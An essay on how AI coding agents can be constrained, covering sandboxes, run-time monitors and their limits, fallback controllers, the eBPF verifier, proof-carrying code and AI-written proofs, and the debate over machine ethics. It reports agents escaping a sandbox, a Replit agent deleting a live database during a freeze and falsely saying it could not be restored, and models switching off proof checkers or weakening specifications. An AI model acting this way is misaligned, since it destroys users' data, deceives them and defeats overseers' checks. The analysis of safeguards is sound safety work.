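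This case is mostly disobedience, although nobody had told the model which set of instructions took priority. "Only to Slack" plainly ruled out GitHub, and the sandbox blocked it as well. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records in the contest credit it.

The same account contains a better example of a gap in the instructions. After adding new safeguards, OpenAI reran some of the earlier tasks, and in one of them stuck searches made all of the model's commands stop responding. The model needed to stop only the searches, but it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity. A person would probably have first asked what else was running, even though the instructions didn't require it.

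The best-known case of an agent deleting live data is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported publicly that the agent had deleted his production database, which held live records, during a freeze when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

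Lemkin's account shows the weakness of a constraint that exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. It adds little to the case that specifications are always incomplete, because it describes disobedience. The set-up was also at fault, because an agent working on an unfinished application could delete live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent confined to the development copy can't delete the live records, even if it ignores its instructions.

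## What can fixed constraints guarantee?

Replit responded to the deleted database by adding a fixed constraint. Such constraints are the main objection to the argument's last step, the claim that the code needs constraints able to judge new cases. Like the cache-folder rule, "no writes outside this folder" covers every situation without listing or judging any.

A fixed constraint can hold in situations nobody foresaw because it tests actions. A laptop can be in more states than anyone could count, but every attempt to write to its disk specifies a location, which is either inside a given folder or outside it. A program bred by a genetic search has to make the same kind of request as one written by an engineer. In general, such a rule allows an action *a* only if some test P(*a*) succeeds. The engineer has to be able to compute P for any action that comes up, but she doesn't have to predict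 which actions will come up or why. Whether such a rule is enough depends on whether some P identifies the harmful actions and whether the computer really enforces P.

### Isolation

A sandbox confines a program to the files, network addresses and other resources that someone has granted it. Programs on an ordinary computer can't write to the disk directly, so they send a request to the operating system. The operating system works out which file the request refers to, checks whether the program may write to it, and either performs the write or returns an error. Working out the file is easy to get wrong. The location "/cache/../photos/wedding.jpg" begins with "/cache", but ".." means "go up one level", so it refers to a file in the photos folder. If the operating system checked only the beginning of the location, a program allowed to write only to the cache folder could overwrite the photograph.

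Memory needs similar protection, which processors usually provide in hardware. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes an alternative called software-based fault isolation, in which a tool edits the program before it runs, adding instructions that check or change memory addresses so that the program never attempts a forbidden access. The paper also cites the principle of least privilege, set out by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975, that a program should have only the access its task requires. For the clean-up job, that might mean permission to list any folder and to delete files in the cache folder, but no network access.

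If all of this works, no file outside the folder changes, whatever program the agent writes. But people have to trust the operating system, the processor and whoever chose the boundary. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated from the internet before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The guarantee also covers only what the program itself does. An agent confined to a project folder could leave a script there that the developer later runs with her own, much wider permissions.

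### Watching a program and halting it

A system checks file permissions separately for each request, but some rules depend on what happened earlier. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which could stop a program from leaking what it read. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it halts the program if it is about to send a message and allows every other step.

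Schneider proved that monitors which observe only the steps of the current run, and can only halt it, can enforce only safety properties, which are roughly rules that some bad thing never happens. Such monitors have no information about other runs the program might have made, so whether a run breaks an enforceable rule must depend on that run alone. They also can't observe future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so they can't allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will correct it. And because they must halt a bad run at some particular step, every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps.

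A promise that something good will eventually happen doesn't meet that requirement. Schneider considers a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller's software from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the software deliver. The software may do nothing, and however long it waits, it could still deliver later. Similarly, a monitor can't enforce "back up the database eventually", but it can enforce "delete no table until a backup exists". People who write constraints for agents can often get much of what they want by turning a promise into a ban.

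However, a monitor can't enforce every safety property. It can enforce "never keep another program waiting for more than 1,000 steps", because halting the program also stops the step count. It can't enforce a ten-second limit, because time keeps passing after the program is halted.

Secrecy is difficult for a different reason. Suppose an agent posts a routine notice at nine o'clock if the company is about to be sold, and at ten o'clock otherwise. Each run looks innocent, and only comparing the two reveals the leak. Because a monitor observes only one run, it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all notices after the agent has read about the sale. That rule also blocks harmless notices.

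A monitor is also useless if the program can alter it or act undetected. Schneider points out that the ban on sending messages works only if whoever wrote it has identified every way to send one, including obscure ones. A coding agent might send one in an email, a web request or even the name of a website it looks up.

### A simple controller in reserve

Halting the software is a poor response in an aircraft or a moving car. Some monitors can instead substitute their own actions, an approach engineers call run-time assurance. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A Simplex system has an advanced controller that may be too complicated to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch. The switch leaves the advanced controller in charge only while the simple one could still take over and keep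 the system safe.

Suppose an AI-written controller is driving a car towards a wall at 20 m/s, and the simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, or 40 metres at this speed. The switch checks ten times a second, so it must also allow for the worst the AI could do before the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it could travel 2.0 metres in that time and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to hand control to the simple controller if the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away.

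The car then stops in time whatever the advanced controller does, even if nobody understands that controller. But this depends on the brakes, sensors and switch working, and on the engineers' figures being right. On a wet road that allowed braking at only 3 m/s², the car would need nearly 69 metres to stop from 20.3 m/s and would hit the wall.

A database agent could have a similar reserve controller that pauses the agent and restores the last snapshot. This works only while there is a safe state to return to. No simple controller can retrieve a customer list that the agent has already emailed to a stranger.

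### Checking a program before it runs

Type systems are the most familiar way to check a program before it runs. The compiler works out each value's type, such as number or text, and rejects a program that tries to multiply a name by a date, usually even if the faulty line could never run. Rice's theorem implies that any checker for such behaviour that always gives an answer and never accepts a bad program will sometimes reject a good one.

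Linux uses a more ambitious checker for eBPF, which lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can filter network traffic very quickly, but a bad memory access there could crash or compromise the whole machine. According to *eBPF verifier*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel checks each program in two passes. The first maps the possible routes through the program and rejects programs with unreachable instructions or loops, although newer versions explore some loops instead. The second follows the routes from the first instruction, simulating each step and recording what every register (a small storage slot) could contain.

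For example, the verifier rejects a program that reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet, counting from zero, without first checking the packet's length, because the packet might be too short. If the program first checks the length and exits when there are fewer than 14 bytes, the verifier accepts the read. The verifier also calculates the range of values a result can take. A byte is between 0 and 255, so 14 times a byte is between 0 and 3,570, and the verifier can use those limits later even though the byte's exact value is unknown.

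These approximations make the verifier reject some safe programs. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to Linux developers, gives an example in which a variable can only be 0 or −134. The verifier keeps a range for the variable and tracks its binary digits separately, so it doesn't record that those digits change together. It therefore treats −136 as possible and checks a path that the program could take only with that value. There the program reads a register before storing anything in it, so the verifier rejects the program for an error that can't occur.

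Kernel users also have to trust the verifier, which has become very complicated. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, warns that bugs in it can let malicious programs through. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) reports that developers have got around the verifier's restrictions by adding "helper functions", which eBPF programs can call to reach unsafe parts of the kernel. The verifier's guarantees don't cover what those functions do.

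### Making the writer supply the proof

Much of the verifier's complexity comes from having to discover why a program is safe. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, gave that job to whoever produces the program. His method has four steps:

1. The user of the code publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and what it can rely on when it starts.
2. The producer derives a logical statement from the program, called a verification condition, and proves it. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
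3. The user receives the program and the proof, derives the verification condition again, and checks each step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the user runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, apply this to a table in which each user has a tag and a data word. The policy lets a user's program read its tag, and lets it write to the data word if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. The verification condition comes from working backwards from the write, which needs a writable data word only if the tag isn't zero, because otherwise the program has already stopped. The earlier read needs a readable tag. The condition is therefore "the tag is readable, and if it isn't zero, the data word is writable", which follows from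 the policy. Without the program's test for zero, the condition would require the data word to be writable always. No valid proof would exist, because the policy doesn't guarantee that.

The user has to trust the policy and the software that derives the condition and checks the proof, but not the producer. If someone tampers with the program and the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried the method on filters for network packets. Each proof needed only one check, which took between one and three milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those made with other safe methods. Necula and Lee generated these proofs automatically, but they considered automating proof generation in general one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

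Linux developers are now considering similar ideas for eBPF. Under Sun's proposal, the kernel would require a proof whenever its own analysis could not show that a program was safe. A solver with more than 500,000 lines of code would find the proof outside the kernel, and a checker of about 5,000 lines would verify it inside. The method let 403 of 512 previously rejected programs pass. Sun later explained that the 512 programs remained after he removed duplicates from 1,588 compiled files, some of which came from the same source program. The result shows that many known rejections are avoidable, but not how often the verifier rejects safe programs in ordinary use. Fink has a prototype that relies more heavily on proofs, though it handles only some eBPF programs so far. He considers defining the safety policy a central problem.

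### AI systems that write proofs

A language model can be the producer in such a scheme, because the checker will reject a false proof however plausible it sounds. Partly for this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He also thinks models may soon write such proofs without human help, which would make them far cheaper. He adds that carefully reviewing AI-written code by hand takes up much of the time the AI saved, whereas people could use proved code without looking at it.

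Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how close models were to this by giving nine of them formal specifications in three languages and asking for both a program and a proof. Each model usually had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The last column of the table covers the 172 problems that appear in all three languages.

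| Language | Best single model, all tasks | Solved by at least one model, all tasks | Solved by at least one model, 172 shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 95.9% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 30.9% | 44.3% | 77.9% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 44.2% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean requires the writer to supply more of the steps. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models also did worse in Lean because most of their training in it was on mathematics. Proofs in Verus have to account for details of real machines, such as numbers too large to store. Most of the programs were under 100 lines, so these rates are weak evidence of how models would do on large projects. The rates are also a year old, and models were improving quickly. On an older test that asked only for proofs of existing Dafny programs, the best model's score had risen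 from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

A much larger result followed in 2026. Lean (2026), the project behind the language, claims in slides that a general-purpose AI autonomously converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved it correct. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, reports that this took about 660 sessions with Claude Code over two months. He lists Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, as the author, so the project had access to expert help that most users would lack. One of the main theorems proved is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, contrasts proofs like this with tests, which give evidence that code works only under the conditions tried.

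*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a weekend spent trying to break the new library. Claude ran over 105 million automated tests and found no memory errors in the library's own code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the file listed the size of its data as several exabytes. No theorems covered the part that reads such files. Claude also found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. If a program requested 2^64 − 1 bytes of memory, the runtime added 24 for its own records. The total was too large to store and wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved far too little memory.

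### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

An incomplete specification can let a useless program pass. The compression theorem alone would also be true of a program that stored every file unchanged, though the library's developers proved other properties as well. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, GenProg's empty list satisfies it, and a model can prove that it does. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from another language, so those solutions had valid proofs about a different task from the one intended.

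This has happened in software that nearly everyone uses. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a WPA2 Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which reset a counter and allowed the attacker to decrypt messages. The key stayed secret, as the proofs had established, but the proofs hadn't required the device to install it only once.

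Sceptics of Kleppmann's prediction focus on this problem. A Hacker News commenter on his post argued that people don't know exactly what they want, and that fewer people could understand a formal specification than could write the code. This is a serious problem when specifying a whole payroll system, but less so for constraints, because a few experts can write "changes no file outside the folder it was given" once and use it for every program. So verified constraints could become routine well before fully verified applications do.

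### Where the guarantees end

A fixed rule can prevent only harms that its checker can recognise from what it observes. A monitor can limit an agent to emailing existing customers, but it can't tell from the address whether the message promises a refund the company never agreed to. It would also miss the legal hold on the old customer messages, because the hold was recorded only in a letter. Engineers can sometimes solve this by changing what the checker observes. If the lawyers mark held tables in the database, a few lines of code can refuse to delete them. Somebody still has to decide which tables to mark, but they can do it before the agent starts, when there is time to think.

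Safe rules can also be too strict to be useful. As Schneider notes, a stricter rule always enforces a looser one, and the strictest rule forbids the program from running at all. People who can't do their work under a rule tend to make exceptions to it, as kernel developers did with helper functions. A slightly looser rule that people leave in place may therefore protect more than a strict one with many exceptions.

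Every proof about a machine is about a model of it, and the real machine may behave differently. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a small difference between the two can allow a false statement to be proved. The researchers used Lean to request one byte of a text from a position far beyond its end. Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Using both results, they could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

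The false proof used an optional command that makes Lean trust compiled code, as a listing of the proof's assumptions showed. Lean's kernel, its small core checker, was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Still, AI systems that write proofs could make such bugs more dangerous, because they search for anything the checker accepts. Bursuc and colleagues had to block solutions that switched off the proof checker or weakened the specification. Independent checkers provide some protection, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Lean lists several alternatives to its original kernel.

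Hardware can also behave differently from the model. Repeatedly accessing some rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used this to escape from a sandbox that used software-based fault isolation, by changing a program's instructions after the sandbox had checked them.

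## Why might a constraint have to judge cases for itself?

A fixed rule ignores almost everything about a case. The cache-folder rule treats wedding photographs, a tax return and an unwanted film trailer the same way. That is good enough if a file's location is enough to distinguish harmful deletions from harmless ones. If it isn't, the constraint must also depend on other facts, such as whether a second copy exists or what else a command will do.

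### An agent that checks its plans for harm

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni worked on almost exactly the problem of the developer's full laptop. In their example, someone tells a software agent to reduce disk use below 90%, and the agent succeeds only by deleting irreplaceable documents that it hadn't copied to tape. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, even if ordered to. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version of that law that a program could apply.

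Their agent is a planner, a program that builds a sequence of actions to reach a goal, using a list of what each action changes. They added a type of instruction called dont-disturb, followed by a condition that the agent must not make false. To protect documents, the instruction is:

dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f is a file on the disk)

Here f can be anything with a file name. The condition is false only if f is neither on the disk nor on tape, so the agent may not delete any file that has no backup.

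A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every item for which C is true in the starting state, W0, still satisfies C after each action, in states W1, W2 and so on. The agent therefore can't delete a protected file and restore it later, because C would be false in between. It doesn't have to repair anything that was wrong before it began. If a rule protects a user's files from being read by others, and one of them is already readable, the agent can leave that file alone.

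This definition has the advantage that no set of dont-disturb rules can contradict itself, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. But it also limits what the rules can express. A dont-disturb rule can't require a company to erase a customer's details, as a privacy law might, because erasing them is a change.

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. It can respond to a possible violation in four ways. The table gives an example of each, using a deletion.

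| Response | When the planner can use it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | The file didn't exist when the job began, because the agent created it as scratch space |
| Confront | The effect depends on a condition that the planner can prevent | Emptying the trash deletes a paper only if it is in the trash, so the agent moves it out first |
| Evade | The planner can stop the effect from breaking the rule | The agent copies the paper to tape before deleting it |
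| Refuse | The planner can't use the others | The agent drops the action and looks for another way to free space |

In Weld and Etzioni's example, the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, which would break the rule if the paper isn't on tape. The planner can't disavow this effect, because the paper existed at the start, or confront it, because the command deletes the paper unconditionally. It must either refuse the action or evade the problem by archiving the paper first. If it can't archive the paper and has no other way to free the space, it should refuse the whole request.

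Checking each action is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rules. Weld and Etzioni considered scoring every possible outcome by how good or bad it was, but an agent looking for the best score might have to examine every plan. With dont-disturb rules, the agent can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking a rule.

### What the rule settles and what the agent works out

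Under this scheme, people decide in advance which losses matter and what takes priority. A dont-disturb rule outranks the user's request, which in turn outranks a weaker kind of rule called restore. For example, a restore rule might have the agent recompress any files it uncompressed during a job, unless the user's request requires them to stay uncompressed.

The agent works out whether this paper is on tape, whether this command would delete it and whether another step would make the deletion acceptable. It can therefore protect a file that nobody mentioned and still free the space, which the cache-folder rule often can't do. But the agent doesn't weigh anything, so it gives a doctoral thesis and an old shopping list the same protection, and it would have to back up even a temporary file that it could easily recreate.

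This puts dont-disturb somewhere between a fixed constraint and one that judges cases for itself. Its test is mechanical, but applying it requires a model of what actions do. Dont-disturb also shows that a constraint can take account of a good deal of context without a theory of ethics.

As often happens with written rules, an agent could still satisfy this one without preserving the paper. It could delete the contents of paper.tex, which would free the space and leave an empty file with the same name. Someone could add a rule about contents, but would then have to anticipate changes that keep the file the right length but make it unreadable.

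A bigger problem is that Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the effects on its list. If the tape copy is corrupt, as the company's database backup was, the agent will delete the only good copy. If the developer edits her paper after the agent archives it, the agent will delete her latest changes. Weld and Etzioni were open about this, and thought that weakening the first two assumptions was the most important problem left.

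They also left trade-offs unsolved. Some jobs legitimately use things up, as making an omelette uses eggs, and a rule to use as little as possible could again require the agent to examine every plan. And they had no good way to make an agent prevent harm it hadn't caused. Such an agent might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working, and they suspected users would find it extremely annoying.

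### Three arguments for judgement

Weld and Etzioni's scheme requires someone to name the losses that matter. Several writers have argued that this isn't enough for systems that meet unfamiliar situations, but their reasons differ and don't all support the same kind of constraint.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, each work on one part of a complicated system, so perhaps nobody understands how the whole will respond to a new combination of inputs. A system that causes harm unknowingly is no more morally to blame than a toaster that starts a fire, but that is little comfort to the people it harms. They conclude that such a system must take possible harm into account when it selects an action. Wallach's later argument for explicit evaluation follows the same reasoning.

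They considered treating ethics as an extra set of constraints, some absolute and others that can give way to competing goals. They thought this would produce only a "bounded morality", which works as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. They underestimate absolute constraints, which can hold in situations that nobody predicted. Their point is stronger for constraints that can give way. If an agent may break one rule for the sake of another, something has to decide whether the reason is good enough, and the designers can't do that for a conflict they didn't foresee.

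Hall distrusted special instructions to protect people because machines cleverer than their makers could find loopholes, reinterpret the instructions or reprogram themselves. He wanted to give machines a general ethics that would be as valuable to them as to people, so they would have a reason to keep it. The loophole argument is persuasive when the system itself interprets the rule, as an agent does with a sentence in its instructions. It is weaker when the operating system enforces the rule, because a file permission works whether or not the program accepts it.

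Hall's argument gives better support to a conscience that makes a machine follow good general rules, even when breaking one looks sensible, than to one that judges each case for itself. He thinks moral codes evolved because societies did better when people obeyed them against their own interests and common sense. The codes reflect long-term effects that the people following them didn't understand, and he says that in this respect "the codes are smarter than the people are". He considers it dangerous to replace such rules with a general principle of doing whatever is best for everyone, because people who revise their own moral codes tend to start by making them more convenient. A machine that worked out the right action for each case could make the same mistake.

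In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky make a third argument by contrasting a toaster with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. A toaster's designer plans for bread, so a cloth put in the toaster may catch fire. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't store a good move for every position, and even if they had, the program would have played no better than they did. They had to give up predicting its moves, but they could justifiably expect those moves to lead towards a win.

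Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the designers of a general-purpose AI can't list safe behaviour for thousands of unfamiliar settings, so they have to specify that the consequences of its actions shouldn't harm people. This works only if the system itself predicts those consequences. The designers must then verify what the system is trying to do, since they can't check what it will do in every setting. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare them to an engineer who has no idea how an aircraft will fly but assures everyone that it is very safe. They accept that such an assurance is worthless without some way to distinguish it from wishful thinking.

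The chess example supports only part of this. Although nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, everyone knew they would be legal, because the rules of chess are fixed and a program can check a move against them. Winning also has an exact definition, which is a large part of why the programmers could be confident about the program's goal. "Not harmful to humans" has no exact definition, so an engineer who wants to verify that a system is trying to avoid harm first has to decide what counts as harm, and will run into many of the difficulties that make the behaviour hard to specify.

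### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety is sometimes thought to show that a simple rule can't control a complicated system. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), set out this mathematical result in the 1950s. "Variety" is the number of possible states or actions.

Suppose the temperature outside a greenhouse has eight possible values, the whole degrees from 12°C to 19°C. The heater is either off, which leaves the greenhouse at the outside temperature, or on, which makes it 4 degrees warmer. A gardener who wants the indoor temperature to vary as little as possible can turn the heater on whenever it is below 16°C outside. Outdoor temperatures of 12 to 15 then become indoor temperatures of 16 to 19, and those of 16 to 19 stay as they are, which leaves four possible indoor temperatures.

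No policy can leave fewer than four possible indoor temperatures. With eight outside temperatures and only two settings, at least four outside temperatures must share a setting. Under any one setting, different outside temperatures produce different indoor ones, so those four produce four different indoor temperatures. In general, if there are D disturbances and R responses, at least D/R outcomes remain. In bits, the eight outside temperatures are 3 and the two settings are 1, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits remain, which is four indoor temperatures.

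The law doesn't apply directly to agents. If it did, a constraint that can only allow or forbid would be too crude for a world with millions of different situations. The law assumes that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, and blocking writes to a file breaks that assumption. The wedding photographs stay unchanged however many different programs try to overwrite them, so one response can deal with any number of disturbances.

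The law is also only about the number of possible outcomes, whether they are good or bad. If the gardener's tomatoes do well anywhere between 16°C and 19°C, two settings are enough. Similarly, a constraint only has to keep outcomes within an acceptable range, not make them identical.

Even where Ashby's law applies, it requires more responses, not judgement. If the heater had eight settings, adding 0 to 7 degrees, the gardener could look up the right one in a printed table, and the greenhouse would always be at 19°C. The case for judgement also needs the premise that nobody can write the table because nobody can list the disturbances. Ashby's law and this premise together support a judging constraint only where blocking isn't an acceptable response and different cases need different treatment.

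### Making machines safe instead of moral

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the idea that dangerous machines need moral reasoning. People have always dealt with dangerous technology by adding safety features or restricting where anyone can use it. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people normally keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the same answer to the argument that unpredictable machines need moral reasoning. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but this does no harm because the program can only play the board game Go.

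They also distinguish between working in a morally important setting and having a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but a human operator makes the decision. They see no reason why machines must take over such decisions, and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that can supposedly reason about ethics.

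This is a good objection to the original argument. Replit's separation of development and live data was a safety feature of this kind, and it didn't require the agent to understand why customer records matter. But AlphaGo, like the care robot, is safe because it can do so little, and a coding agent restricted as tightly couldn't do most of its work.

Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* that a machine designed only for safety reacts in certain basic ways and can't adjust to novel ethical situations. The first part is fair, but a sandbox can protect the photographs without adjusting. However, it can't recognise a case in which the right action lies outside the sandbox.

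The philosopher Fabio Fossa gives a more convincing reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight machine ethicists and commentators answer the critique separately. He argues that the task determines whether a machine has a moral role. If a task requires moral judgement from a person, a machine that does it without supervision takes over that part of the job too. When an agent working in the company's database must choose between a customer's right to erasure and a legal hold, its designers can give it a simple rule to follow, but they can't make the choice morally neutral.

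Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape from a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the example to question whether machines should stop people from misusing them. It also shows why a constraint might need to consider context, because the breathalyser's fixed test has a terrible result when it ignores why she is driving. But the example is also a warning about constraints that judge cases for themselves, since the car would have great difficulty finding out what was happening in the house. An override that records its use might work better than a fixed test or a judging constraint, because it would leave the judgement to the driver.

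### How easily a helpful robot became a harmful one

A machine that can predict what would hurt someone can use the prediction to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots. One played a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, the helper, had that information.

About once a second, the helper compared five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action and gave high scores to results that left the "human" far from the wrong button. It then carried out the best action if that scored clearly better than the worst. The helper waved and pointed to the correct button when the human walked towards the wrong one, and did nothing if the human was already going the right way.

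Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of the program, which determined whose result counted:

- With the human's score, the robot helped.
- With the robot's own score, it went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did.
- With the human's score multiplied by −1, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was heading for the right one.

They concluded that engineering can't prevent such misuse and that legislation has to. They considered making a robot check its ethical rules with a secure server before it could operate, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. In a later Robohub article, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that he had come to doubt whether anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

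The experiment used a very simple program, but the risk it illustrates is real. How much a judging constraint adds to that risk depends on what the system can already do. A coding agent that can work out which tables a company relies on could use that knowledge to choose what to destroy, even without a constraint. Most of that dangerous ability comes from making the agent useful. The constraint would add much more risk to a simple robot that would otherwise have no model of people's aims.

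The harm from reversing a judge also depends on whether it can choose actions or only veto them. The helper robot's ethical program chose its actions, so reversing the program's score made the robot actively mislead people. A reversed judge that could only veto would block harmless actions and allow harmful ones, but the rest of the system would still have to propose the harmful ones.

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2018), Cave, Nyrup and colleagues point out that machines without ethical reasoning are also vulnerable to errors and tampering, so avoiding ethical reasoning wouldn't solve the problem. They still consider it a serious argument against ethical reasoning that it may be especially easy to corrupt. They also warn that a machine that can explain its ethical reasons convincingly might persuade people to accept a harmful decision, which a corrupted file permission couldn't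 do.

### The loss of predictability

People can often plan around a fixed rule even if they dislike it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that judges follow earlier decisions where they can, which lets people write contracts knowing how a court will treat them. They argue that an algorithm that takes over a social function should be predictable to the people it governs for the same reason. This is in tension with their argument that nobody will be able to foresee a general AI's particular actions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise a similar objection to machine ethicists, who say both that robots need morality because they are unpredictable and that morality will make people trust them.

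Allen and colleagues describe how Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and didn't use one of his credit cards until he had almost reached the Pacific. When he tried to buy petrol with it, the card company's computer classified the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. He phoned the company, and a person removed the flag after hearing his explanation. He could have planned for a published spending limit, but he had no practical way to anticipate how the computer would classify the purchase. The mistake did little harm because he could reach someone with the authority to correct it.

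Cave and colleagues note that people may tolerate an occasional error from one person, but a small systematic error could do great damage if every copy of a system makes it. Machines also fail in cases where people usually wouldn't, so the methods organisations use to catch human mistakes may not catch these failures.

Courts judge new cases all the time and are still fairly predictable, because they publish their decisions and follow them. A constraint that judges cases could do the same, although it would then repeat its early mistakes until someone overruled them.

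Engineers can also limit where the machine exercises judgement. In a paper with colleagues, Adam Poulsen argues for "limited moral freedom", under which a robot makes ethical decisions only in situations its designers have chosen, and never where those decisions could interfere with its safety measures. A care robot could adapt its treatment of a patient to that patient's values. A surgical robot should make no such decisions, because a change of plan during an operation could injure someone. This approach lets designers predict the worst outcomes while leaving some details for the robot to decide.

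### Who checks the judge?

The argument for constraints that judge cases also seems to apply to those constraints. A constraint that judges new cases is itself a program, often one that nobody fully understands, and it will encounter situations its designers didn't foresee. If such a program needs a judge, then each judge needs another, and there is no obvious place to stop.

One way to stop is to prove something about the first judge. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, modelled an "ethical consequence engine", a component that selects a robot's actions by their predicted results. They used model checking, an automated search through the states that a model can reach, to verify that the engine selects actions that keep people out of harm's way whenever it can. This guarantees how the judge applies its standards, but doesn't establish that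 the standards are right. Someone must already have ranked the people and outcomes the engine considers, because it can't work out ethical priorities for itself. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also thought the engine too simple for many situations, such as when a home robot has to balance privacy against a duty to report something.

The proof returns the final judgement to the people who chose the priorities. Weld and Etzioni's scheme does the same, since a person writes each dont-disturb rule. This ends the regress by making the machine's part more mechanical, but the people who set the priorities still can't foresee every case.

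Another way is to limit the damage that a bad judge can do. Suppose a fixed rule allows a set of actions P, and the agent may take only those actions in P that the judge also approves. Then the agent can't take any action outside P, however bad the judge is. If P confines the agent to a copy of the database, a bad judge might let it ruin the copy, but the live records are safe. This guarantee doesn't require a second judge to check the first. It disappears if the judge can grant exceptions to P, because one wrong approval can then allow a forbidden action.

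However, people may respond to a judge by loosening the fixed rule. Allen and colleagues say moral decision-making would have the benefit of letting people use machines in settings they would otherwise consider too risky. That may be worth doing if the judge is good, but a company that loosens the rule because it trusts the judge gives up some protection against the judge's mistakes. Adding a judge could therefore leave the company less safe overall.

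### Where no fixed test is good enough

Cave and colleagues give the clearest account of when a machine might need ethical reasoning. They distinguish causal complexity, where many factors can combine in ways nobody can list, from moral complexity. An automated factory can be causally very complex, but if the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks in, one rule is enough. Detecting the person may be technically difficult, but once the system has done so, it has no ethical question left to answer. A cash machine is simpler still, because its designers already considered fraud and it only has to check the card, the PIN and the withdrawal limit.

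On this account, a situation is morally complex if people can't formulate a general and fully specific principle for what to do and the morally different cases are too open-ended to list. This can happen when duties conflict, such as the duties to protect a patient's health and to respect the patient's freedom to refuse treatment. It can also happen when the system must weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing something, or when it isn't clear which features of the situation matter.

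The first condition can't be meant literally, because "delete nothing" is both general and fully specific. It makes sense only if the principle must also give acceptable results, including enough useful work. People can reasonably disagree about how much lost work is acceptable, so they can disagree about whether a particular job needs judgement.

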